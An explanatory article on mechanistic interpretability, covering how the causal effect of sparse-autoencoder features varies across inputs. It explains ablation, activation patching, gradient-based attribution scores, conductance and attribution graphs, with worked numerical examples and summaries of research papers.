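# How the causal effect of a model's internal features varies across inputs, and how to map it

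## What it means for a feature to matter on one input

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It computes these probabilities through many layers of intermediate numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what those numbers do. Much of this research studies features, which are patterns among the numbers that researchers treat as single variables, such as a pattern that appears when the text contains an apostrophe. To test whether a feature affects the output, researchers remove it and see what changes.

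The same feature can determine the next word in one sentence and make no difference in another, or even push the model towards the wrong word. Researchers nevertheless tend to report a single score per feature, its global importance, averaged over a dataset. People who want to explain a particular answer need to know how well that score applies to that input. This is even more important for people who plan to monitor or edit a model through a single feature.

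### Activations, logits and features

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a language model processes text for readers outside the field. The model first splits the text into tokens; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four. It maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises one layer at a time. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. The activations at one position across all layers make up the residual stream, the running state for that token. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron. The attention part consists of several parallel units called heads and brings in information from earlier positions, while the multilayer perceptron works on each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream.

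The model's last step turns the final vector into one raw score, a logit, for each item in the vocabulary. The model then gets probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with a prompt about John and Mary at a store that ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The sensible continuation is "Mary". The logit difference is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", and the effect of a component that only makes names in general more likely cancels out in the subtraction.

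They prefer the logit difference to other measures because the parts of a model add their contributions together, and a contribution to the residual stream is roughly a contribution to the logit difference. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But an intervention that simply damages the model can also lower the wrong answer's logit, which makes the damage look like an improvement in the logit difference.

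A single coordinate of an activation usually doesn't stand for one thing, since single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text. A common hypothesis is that models represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap a little. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from this hypothesis.

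A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such directions. The version that Cunningham and colleagues trained takes an activation x and computes a list of coefficients,

c = ReLU(Mx + b),

where M and b are weights that training adjusts and ReLU turns negative values into zero. It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions,

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, and the penalty drives most of them to zero. Each direction f is a feature. Its coefficient c on a given token measures how strongly the feature is active there, and researchers say the feature "fires" when c is above zero. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses SAEs with about 16,000 features for activations of 2,304 dimensions, and about 100 of those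 features fire on a typical token.

Cunningham and colleagues found one feature that fires almost only on apostrophes. When they removed it, the logit for "s" fell most, as one would expect if the model uses the feature to complete possessives and words like "let's". The feature doesn't fire on every apostrophe, and other features in the same dictionary fire on the ones in "they'll" and "don't".

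Finding out what a feature does to the output takes a separate experiment from finding out what makes it fire. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares features whose weights point to a coherent set of output tokens with control features that fire at the same position in the same prompt and whose directions have nearly the same length. The experimenters removed each feature and measured the change in the whole output distribution by its KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Median divergences were between 0.02 and 0.38 for the first kind of feature and between 0.0001 and 0.005 for the controls, so a feature can be active and have almost no effect on the output. The controls were not matched on how strongly they fired, which may explain some of the gap.

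### Ways of removing a feature

Zero ablation sets the feature's coefficient c to zero. In practice, researchers subtract c·f from the activation at each token position and leave everything else unchanged. Subtraction keeps the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the SAE's errors don't affect the result.

For many components zero is an odd choice. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect that zero is a neutral state for the output of, say, an attention head. Mean ablation substitutes the average value over some dataset. Resample ablation substitutes the value that the component took in a run on another input. For an SAE feature one formula covers all of these,

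x′ = x − (c − r)·f,

with r standing for zero, the mean or the borrowed value.

The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference on average. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes switching off the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance dropped by 40.6% with zero ablation and by 36.3% with mean ablation. These figures are averages, so the two methods could still disagree about individual problems.

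Coding details can matter much more. An experimenter can zero out a head either before or after the step that mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer. After the mixing, the numbers no longer belong to one head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares the two methods on a simple copying task. The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, which is practically none, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. A reader of an ablation result therefore needs to know exactly which numbers the experimenters overwrote.

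Activation patching makes the substitution more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a typical run:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one.
4. See how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

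If they change, the activation carried some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Everything the prompts share (the language, the fact that the question is about a place) stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues did the same with SAE features, changing the residual stream only along the directions of the features they were testing.

Copying a value from an altered prompt into the original tests whether the original value was necessary for the behaviour, while copying from the original into the altered prompt tests whether that value is sufficient to restore it. If the output needs both components A and B, replacing either one's original value breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but replacing only one doesn't break it, so a removal test can miss a component that contributes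 to the behaviour.

### The effect on a single input

All of this leads to a simple definition. Take an input x and an output measure m, for instance the logit difference. The per-input effect of a feature is

effect(x) = m(x, feature intact) − m(x, feature removed).

A positive effect means that the feature raised the measure on this input, and a negative effect means that it lowered it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example of a negative effect. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Setting one feature to zero raised that probability to 0.403, so the feature's effect on this prompt was −0.054.

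Statisticians define the effect of a drug on a patient in the same way, as the difference between how the patient does with the drug and how the same patient would have done without it. A doctor only ever sees one of these outcomes. Medical trials compare groups instead, which gives the average effect but not the effect on any one person.

In a neural network, the experimenter can run the same input twice, once with the feature and once without, and subtract one result from the other. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this "almost the opposite" of most real-world causal analysis, because researchers know every parameter of the system, can intervene as often as they like and can read every value at once. However, the variables have no obvious meaning. In causal inference, the change after patching is called an indirect effect, the part of an input's influence on the output that passes through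 the chosen component. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) uses the term in that sense.

The effect of one well-defined intervention on one prompt can be measured without averaging, and the measurement has no sampling error. Uncertainty arises when researchers generalize to prompts they haven't run. The practical obstacle is compute. Testing every feature in a 16,000-feature dictionary on a few thousand prompts takes tens of millions of runs, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead.

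### Summaries, and what they lose

Several statistics can summarize a feature's effects across a set of inputs. The mean effect is the average of the signed effects, and the mean absolute effect is the average of their sizes, ignoring sign. The standard deviation measures how widely the effects spread around the mean. Other options are the share of inputs whose effect has the opposite sign to the mean, and the mean within a subgroup, such as all prompts in French.

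Suppose a feature has an effect of +2 on four prompts, −2 on another four and 0 on the remaining two. The mean effect is 0, the mean absolute effect is 16/10 = 1.6, and the standard deviation is about 1.8. Someone who saw only the mean would conclude that the feature is irrelevant, although it shifts the output on eight of the ten prompts. The mean absolute effect reveals these shifts, but it would also be 1.6 for a feature with an effect of +1.6 on every prompt. If the effect on one of the −2 prompts were +2 instead, the mean would be 0.4 and the mean absolute effect would still be 1.6, while the effect on 30% of the prompts would be opposite in sign to the mean.

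Published methods differ on this point. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares several ways of scoring attention heads, following the conventions of the original papers. One method averages the absolute values of the scores on each example, while another sums the signed scores over the dataset and takes the absolute value of the total. On the ten prompts, the first convention would give 1.6 and the second 0. A head could rank near the top under one convention and at the bottom under the other, even if its score on every prompt were the same in both.

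The problem is older than language models. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) looked at plots of how a model's average prediction changes as one input variable changes. When variables interact, the average curve can hide very different individual curves, so they drew one curve for each observation.

Splitting the inputs into subgroups often explains why effects cancel. Suppose the feature in the example raises the logit of "Mary" by 2 whenever a Mary appears in the prompt, and the output measure is the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. Mary is the correct answer in four prompts and the wrong one in four, and two prompts don't mention her. The subgroup means are +2, −2 and 0, with no spread within each group. The feature did the same thing in all eight prompts with a Mary, and the sign flipped only because the measure depends on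 which name is correct. If the experimenter had measured the logit of "Mary" minus that of the other name, all eight effects would have been +2.

Statisticians call a subgroup mean of this kind a conditional average treatment effect. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms* (2024) explains that such means are useful because a mechanism need not be active in every unit of a population, and differences between groups may hint at where it is active. The groups must be defined by something other than the effects themselves, because anyone can sort ten prompts by the sign of their effects afterwards and get two subgroups.

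Averaging over inputs can also hide the effect of a rare feature. Suppose a feature fires on 1 input in 1,000 and shifts the logit difference by 5 when it does. Its mean effect is 0.005. A second feature is always active and always contributes 0.01, which is too small to notice on any input. The second feature still ranks higher by mean effect, and taking absolute values doesn't change the ranking.

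| Made-up feature | Mean effect | Mean absolute effect | Standard deviation | Largest absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 on four prompts, −2 on four, 0 on two | 0 | 1.6 | 1.79 | 2 |
| 5 on 1 input in 1,000, otherwise 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.16 | 5 |
| 0.01 on every input | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The rare feature may also never fire in a random sample. With 200 inputs, the chance of this is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, and in that case its measured importance is exactly zero.

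Rates like this are common in large dictionaries. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, studied SAEs of different sizes on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Nearly all of the 16,384 features in the smallest SAE fired on more than 1 token in 10,000, but only about a quarter of the 1,048,576 features in the largest did (249,566). The number of features whose mean absolute effect, as estimated from gradients, passed a fixed threshold rose only from 328 to 1,427. Sarkar and Deka take this slow growth as a sign that the layer has a limited number of directions that affect the output. That may be right, but rarity would produce some of the same pattern. If a larger dictionary splits one feature into ten rarer ones, each as strong as the original when it fires, the average effect of each is about a tenth of the original's.

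*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes the same problem in medicine, but for a model's inputs rather than its internal features. In a model that predicts mortality, some test results had low average importance but mattered enormously for a few patients, because extreme values are rare and dangerous. The paper argues against bar charts of average importance because they combine the size of an effect and its prevalence into one number, while a plot with one dot per patient shows them separately.

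### Strength and sensitivity

A feature's effect varies both because the feature is more active on some inputs than on others and because the rest of the network doesn't always respond to it equally strongly. The medical model shows the second reason on its own, since the same blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for young patients than for older ones.

Guo and colleagues make the split precise. Zeroing a feature moves the activation by a distance equal to the feature's strength, and the output responds in proportion to its local sensitivity, the rate at which the measure changes per unit of movement in that direction. For small changes,

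effect(x) ≈ strength(x) × sensitivity(x),

summed over token positions. Averaging over inputs gives

mean effect ≈ mean strength × mean sensitivity + covariance of strength and sensitivity.

The last term, the covariance, can account for most of the mean effect. Suppose a feature fires on one prompt in ten, with strength 5, and the output is sensitive to it only on that prompt, at a rate of 1. The mean strength is 0.5 and the mean sensitivity is 0.1, so their product is 0.05, but the true mean effect is 0.5. The other 0.45 is the covariance, which is large because the feature fires exactly where the output is sensitive to it. Guo and colleagues show that rare firing can make the covariance larger than the product of the means, and in their experiments on GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 this happened for a substantial share of the features they had selected.

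Guo and colleagues' "Turkish" prompt shows that strength alone can be badly misleading. The feature that moved the probability from 0.349 to 0.403 ranked only 23rd when features were ordered by how they vary with the model's answers across prompts. Zeroing the top-ranked feature changed the activation four times as much but barely changed the probability. They chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it can't be used to estimate how common such reversals are.

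Better evidence on that comes from Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*. The experiment ablated SAE features in Pythia-410M 303 times, each time on a particular text, and compared the measured KL divergence with two predictions. The feature's activation strength alone ranked the ablations quite well, with a correlation of 0.896. A prediction that also used the local sensitivity of the output reached 0.997. Activation strength seems to account for most of the ranking here. But the 303 cases pool 57 different features, and a good ranking across features doesn't guarantee a good one across inputs for any single feature. KL divergence also can't be negative, so these results don't show whether a feature helped or hurt.

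A feature has a strength at every token, and it may affect the prediction from several tokens earlier. On GPT-2 and the Gemma models, Guo and colleagues found that about a third of their selected features had a real estimated effect that a test at the last token alone would miss. Almost none of these features ever fired at the last token. Showing that a feature was inactive on an input therefore requires checking every token.

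### Relative to what?

The size of a feature's effect means little unless one knows what value replaced the feature's own. Suppose that a feature has strength 3 on some prompt and an average strength of 1 over the dataset, and that each unit of strength changes the logit difference by 0.5. Zero ablation then gives an effect of 1.5, and mean ablation gives an effect of 1. Substituting the value from a second prompt where the strength is also 3 gives an effect of 0. All three results are correct, but the last intervention tests whether the feature accounts for the difference between the two prompts, and it doesn't.

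For features that rarely fire, the mean is so close to zero that the first two are nearly the same. If a feature fires often, mean ablation adds some of it to inputs where it was inactive, and the experimenter can record an effect caused by that addition.

With patching, the choice of second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda pair "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" to find the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Pairing the first prompt with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would pick out the parts that represent the language. A feature for Italian text could have a large effect in the second experiment and none in the first.

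The choice of output measure matters just as much. Suppose removing a feature reduces the right answer's lead by 2 logits. If the lead was 5, the top answer stays the same and accuracy doesn't change, but if the lead was 1, the top answer changes. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise against using accuracy and rank for exploratory work, where one component among many may get all the credit for a change they produced together by pushing the model past a threshold. They suggest computing several measures, which takes little extra computation once the run is done.

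A feature's effect also depends on the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that produced it. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used SAEs from three families to delete features that fire on a single token in six models. The token's logit fell in 178 of 208 combinations of setting and layer. The size of the effect depended more on the SAE family than on the size of the model. With one family, LlamaScope, the token returned to within twice its earlier rank 96 to 98% of the time.

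The measured effect also depends on the set of inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold for the prompts tested and don't show how the model behaves on others. The mix of prompts also changes the mean effect. In the example with Mary, the feature had a mean effect of 0 on the balanced dataset, but it would have a mean effect of 1.2 on a dataset where Mary is the right answer on eight prompts and the wrong one on two.

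## Attribution scores for a single prompt

Removing features one at a time gives their exact effects on a given input, but each removal requires a separate run of the model. Gradients take much less computation. A single backward pass, the same computation developers use in training, gives the rate at which the output changes with respect to every number inside the network. Researchers multiply these rates by the size of the intended change to estimate the effects of thousands of features at once, and they call the estimates attribution scores. The scores are accurate where the output changes almost linearly with the feature, but they can be badly wrong elsewhere.

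### Estimating an effect from a gradient

Suppose a feature has the value a_clean on the prompt under study, and an experimenter wants to replace it with a_patch, its value on a second prompt. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the exact result as the indirect effect,

IE = m(x, with a set to a_patch) − m(x).

This is the per-input effect with its sign reversed, since it subtracts the intact run from the altered one. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the first term by starting at a_clean and following the slope there:

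m(x, with a set to a_patch) ≈ m(x) + (∂m/∂a at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean).

Subtracting m(x) from both sides leaves

IE ≈ (∂m/∂a at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean).

This estimate is called attribution patching. It takes one forward pass on each prompt to get the two values and one backward pass to get the gradients, however many features there are. For zero ablation, a_patch is 0, so the size of the estimate is the feature's strength times the output's local sensitivity to that feature.

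The estimate fails when the slope changes between the feature's old and new values. Suppose the output measure is min(a, 1), so it rises with a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat. If a is 3 and the experimenter removes the feature, the measure falls from 1 to 0. But the gradient at a = 3 is 0, so attribution patching predicts no drop. Researchers call this saturation. The estimate can also be too large. Raising a from 0.5 to 3 increases the measure by 0.5, but the slope of 1 at a = 0.5 predicts an increase of 2.5.

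Integrated gradients replace the slope at the starting point with the average slope over the whole path:

IE ≈ (a_patch − a_clean) × average of ∂m/∂a between a_clean and a_patch.

In the example, the slope is 0 from 3 to 1 and 1 from 1 to 0. The average slope is 1/3, and multiplying it by −3 gives −1, which is the correct change. With infinitely many points along the path, the method is exact for a single feature. Marks and colleagues use ten points. With their spacing, four of the ten (0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9) lie on the sloping part, so the estimated drop would be 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 instead of 1.

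The extra accuracy requires more runs. A feature in layer 3 and one in layer 5 need separate runs, because changing the first also changes the second. On Pythia-70M, a small model with six layers, Marks and colleagues found plain attribution patching accurate for most SAE features. It underestimated effects in the first multilayer perceptron and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients gave considerably better estimates.

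### Conductance

A version of integrated gradients that needs less compute changes the model's input instead of changing its features directly. The experimenter blends the token vectors of the two prompts in K small steps, runs the model on each blend, and averages each component's gradient over the steps. The same series of runs provides the gradients for every component in the model.

The trouble is that a feature rarely moves at a constant speed while the input does. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue for weighting each gradient by the distance the feature covers in that step, which gives a score called conductance. If a_k is the feature's value at step k and g_k is the gradient there, the two scores are

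integrated gradients = (a_K − a_0) × (g_0 + g_1 + … + g_{K−1}) / K,

conductance = g_0(a_1 − a_0) + g_1(a_2 − a_1) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1}).

Suppose the saturating feature now rises from 0 to 3 and passes 1 a tenth of the way along the input's path. Its true effect is 1, but integrated gradients give it a score of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. A second feature rises steadily from 0 to 1 and adds half its value to the output, so its true effect and its score are both 0.5. Integrated gradients therefore rank the weaker feature first. With small enough steps, conductance gives the true effects, 1 and 0.5.

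Wu and colleagues prove that for any output that is a sum of separate branches, one per component, conductance gives a larger absolute score to a branch if patching it changes the output more. They call this property additive order preservation and show that integrated gradients lack it. Conductance has it because gradient times movement, added up along the path, equals the total change in the branch, which is also what patching the branch measures. Transformers add their components' contributions together in the residual stream, but later layers mix them again, so the theorem covers a real model only to first order.

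Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for the same task, used each set to select the model's most important connections, and compared the selections. On GPT-2 and Pythia models, the selections overlapped at least as much when connections were scored with conductance as when they were scored with integrated gradients. Some of the disagreement between samples therefore seems to come from the scoring method. Different prompt templates for the same task also led to different circuits, and better scoring doesn't remove those differences.

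### Scores for subject-verb agreement

The main worked example in *Sparse Feature Circuits* is a grammar task. The task compares the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", using the log probability of "are" minus that of "is" as the measure. A feature that detects plural nouns would be inactive on the first prompt and active on the second. Patching its value from the second prompt into the first should increase this difference, so the feature would get a positive score.

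Marks and colleagues score each SAE feature separately at each token position, along with the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Their sentences follow four templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars", in which a given position always has the same grammatical role, so they can average the signed scores at each position. In ordinary text the positions don't correspond, so they sum a feature's scores over all positions in each text and then average the sums over texts. In both cases they keep the features whose scores are largest in absolute value.

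Averaging signed scores could make opposite effects cancel. The experimenters avoid the most obvious case by defining the measure separately for each pair, as the model's output for the verb form that suits the second prompt minus its output for the form that suits the first. A plural detector then scores positive whether patching switches it on in a singular sentence or off in a plural one. If a feature helps with some nouns and hurts with others, its effects can still cancel in the average.

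Fewer than 100 features and error terms reproduced most of the model's preference for the right verb, while it took about 1,500 neurons to reproduce half of it. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because a single error term is a whole vector containing everything the SAE missed at that point. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely reduced performance.

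The test also excluded the earliest layers, because features there tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained different words from the sentences used to find the circuit. A feature that responds to "manager", for example, can be essential in sentences containing that word and irrelevant in all others, so its average score is a poor guide to its effect in either case.

Raising the threshold until 86 nodes remained produced a graph small enough for a person to read for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like". Its features make grammatical sense. Some detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause that follows it, and a third group promotes the matching verb form. But the graph's faithfulness was only 0.21, meaning it accounted for about a fifth of the behaviour.

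### Learning a ranking instead of averaging one

An alternative to averaging per-prompt scores is to train a ranking directly on the dataset. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, do this as follows:

1. Give every component a score of 0.
2. Draw a pair of prompts and a random number k of components to keep.
3. Turn the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher scores giving higher values.
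4. Run the model on the first prompt with each component set to a blend. A component with mask value 0.8 gets 80% of its own value and 20% of its value on the second prompt.
5. Adjust the scores so that the output moves towards the right answer for the first prompt, and repeat with a new pair and a new k.

Because k keeps changing, the scores have to work for both small and large circuits, so they rank all the components. After one step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores are a form of integrated gradients. Further steps can correct them for interactions between components that change together.

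The method ranked first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well methods locate the components behind a task, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under the curve of faithfulness as the circuit grows from 0.1% of the components to all of them. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits' outputs favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model's do, presumably because the ranking leaves out components that work against it. This helps find components with negative effects, but it doesn't describe how the full model arrives at its answer. Arora and colleagues note that the score can far exceed 1 and favours large circuits, so they add a second measure that counts how often the circuit gives the right answer and puts more weight on small circuits. On that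 measure, their method beat integrated gradients for some types of component and scored slightly lower for others.

The result is still one ranking per dataset. Arora and colleagues suggest, as future work, training a network to produce scores for each example.

### Three reasons why scores differ between prompts

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the first-order estimate into three factors that can each vary with the prompt. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by P, the total probability of a set of tokens associated with it. An intervention moves the activation by a vector v, and the logits change by approximately u = Jv, where J is the matrix of gradients of the logits. Passing this change through the step that converts logits to probabilities gives

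ΔP ≈ Σ pᵢrᵢuᵢ − (Σ pᵢrᵢ)(Σ pᵢuᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of token i and rᵢ is 1 if the token belongs to the concept and 0 if not. The right-hand side is the covariance of r and u, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

ΔP ≈ SD(u) × SD(r) × correlation(r, u).

Shafran and Geva call SD(u) the capacity, SD(r) the responsiveness, and the correlation the alignment. The capacity is large if the intervention changes the logits of plausible tokens by different amounts. The responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), so it is small if the concept is almost impossible or almost certain in this context. The alignment is positive if the tokens whose logits rise tend to be the concept's own.

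Responsiveness alone can make the effect differ greatly between prompts. Suppose an intervention adds a small amount d to the logit of every token in the concept and leaves the other logits unchanged. Then ΔP ≈ P(1 − P) × d, which is 0.25d on a prompt where P is 0.5 and about 0.001d, or 250 times smaller, on a prompt where P is 0.001. An experimenter who measured a logit difference would not see this gap, because that measure is computed without converting logits to probabilities.

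Their experiment covered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 50 concepts and 16,000 passages of web text. For each concept, they took the average activation on texts that express it, subtracted the average on neutral texts and added the resulting direction to the model's activations. They then compared cases in the top and bottom quarter of each factor. Low capacity reduced the measured effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it and suppress the concept. This pattern follows from the algebra for tiny interventions, and in the experiment it also held for interventions of ordinary size.

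The prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" illustrates the role of alignment. Shafran and Geva added a direction for "green" at each position in turn and estimated its effect on the next word. The last position had more than three times the capacity of the earlier ones, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The estimated effect was therefore 3.2 times larger at "green" than at the last position, seven tokens later.

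The direction that would most promote a concept also varied between contexts. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2 (1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated). A direction taken from another context reached at most 40% of the alignment of the context's own best direction, so even the best fixed direction would be a compromise.

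### Attribution graphs

A feature's score for the output doesn't show which other features it acts through. An attribution graph adds this information for one prompt by estimating how much each active feature contributes to each later one. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built an early version in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They inserted SAEs and transcoders into a model to make the connections between features linear, so they could compute the effects without approximation. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts the output of a multilayer perceptron from its input.

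Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied a similar idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer model in *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced the multilayer perceptrons with transcoders whose features can write to every later layer. For each prompt, they then held fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from earlier ones, and the factors that rescale activations between layers. They also added back the transcoders' errors on that prompt, so the output matched the original model's exactly.

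With all of this fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum over earlier features and error terms. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

edge(s, t) = strength of s × weight from s to t,

so a feature with strength 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the next one. The complete graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. The pruning algorithm adds up a node's influence along all paths to the output, after taking absolute values of the edges or setting the negative ones to zero. A high rank in the pruned graph therefore doesn't show that the feature helped the answer.

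*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that builds such graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. It needs only a single prompt, whereas earlier tools required a dataset and a chosen output measure. By default, it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they cover 95% of the probability. Users can also trace back from a logit difference and test the graph's predictions by setting any feature to a new value.

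In one of Anthropic's examples, the model completes "36+59=". The graph contains one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, leaving the tens digit intact. This fits the graph, but suppressing the features for the 9 produced 91, which has no equally neat explanation. Suppression here meant setting features to the negative of their original values, which is twice as large a change as setting them to zero.

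Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in their attribution graphs with the measured effect of ablating the first on the second. Across many pairs of features, the rank correlation was 0.72. When they perturbed the replacement model and the original model in the same way, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. They use the graphs to generate hypotheses and test them with interventions, which seems right given these results.

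Some causes can't appear in the graph. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph links this prediction to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show why the model attended to that word, because the attention patterns are fixed. A feature that acts only by redirecting attention would get no edge for that effect, even if removing it changed the answer. The graph also leaves out inactive features by default. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that known names switch off, and the model answers partly because they are inactive.

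### Features that enter and leave

Attribution graphs also assume that an intervention leaves the set of active features unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested this assumption on SAEs that keep only the k highest-scoring features at each position. In the main test case, k was 16 out of 32,768 features. If the cutoff is 1.00, a feature with a score of 0.99 gets a coefficient of 0, and raising its score by 0.02 makes the coefficient jump to 1.01. A gradient computed before the intervention does not capture this jump.

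These jumps were common. Across five pairs of SAEs in neighbouring layers, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74 to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for 73 to 84% of the sum of squared changes in coefficients. With SAEs that keep every feature with a positive score, features crossing zero accounted for only 5%, because their coefficients grow smoothly from zero. Li didn't measure the fixed per-feature thresholds used in Anthropic's transcoders, but a coefficient also jumps there when its feature crosses the threshold.

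Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to the scores of all features, including inactive ones, and then selects the top k again. In the main test case, this reduced the median error in the predicted coefficients from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

The margin graph predicted the coefficients more accurately than the standard graph, but its coefficients gave worse predictions of the model's output. Li inserted each graph's predicted coefficients into the model on a subject-verb agreement task and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the true change. The average error was 0.285 with the margin graph and 0.146 with the standard graph, while predicting no change gave 0.237. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction can shift more than the model's activation does, and the reconstruction error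 changes to make up the difference. Li kept that error at its old value when inserting the coefficients. A feature can therefore switch on in the SAE while the model's own activation hardly changes, so a claim that one feature activated another may be partly about the SAE's cutoff.

Rerunning the model is also faster than using the margin graph when there are few interventions to test. On a data-centre GPU, testing 48 interventions took 2.93 milliseconds by rerunning the model and 10.3 milliseconds with the margin graph.

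### Weights that apply to every prompt

Graphs for single prompts are hard to combine. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A feature that promoted the word in one prompt's graph could therefore play no part in the next prompt.

Some quantities in the transcoder don't depend on the prompt. When feature s writes to the residual stream and feature t reads from it directly, their connection strength is the inner product of the direction s writes (summed over the layers in between) and the direction t reads. Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight, V. It covers only the direct route, because connections that pass through attention change with the attention pattern.

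Virtual weights suffer from interference. Because feature directions overlap, even unrelated features end up with nonzero weights between them. If two features never fire on the same text, a large weight between them has no effect on anything the model normally does. Ranking connections by V therefore brings up many that make no sense. Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter them out by using how often features fire together:

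ERA = V × average of (a_s where t is active, 0 elsewhere),

TWERA = V × average of (a_s × a_t) / average of a_t.

Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the direct contribution from s to t averaged over a dataset, so it undervalues connections between rare features. Suppose V is 2 and both features are active only on the same 1 in 1,000 tokens, with strengths of 3 for s and 1 for t. ERA is then 0.006. The target-weighted version, TWERA, divides by the average strength of t and gives 6, which is the size of the contribution when t is active.

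Neither version handles inhibition well. If s always switches t off, the two never fire together and both scores are 0, however important the connection is. Ameisen and colleagues also found that TWERA gives high scores to some connections with tiny virtual weights merely because their features often fire together. They got better results by restricting the inputs. Among features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, they found most connections interpretable. For instance, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into features for answers ending in 5.

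*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) demonstrates interference directly in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. The paper rewrites the model as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest weight from the token "IN" to an output makes the model more likely to predict "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight exists because thousands of tokens and features share a 256-dimensional residual stream, and it only makes the model's predictions worse.

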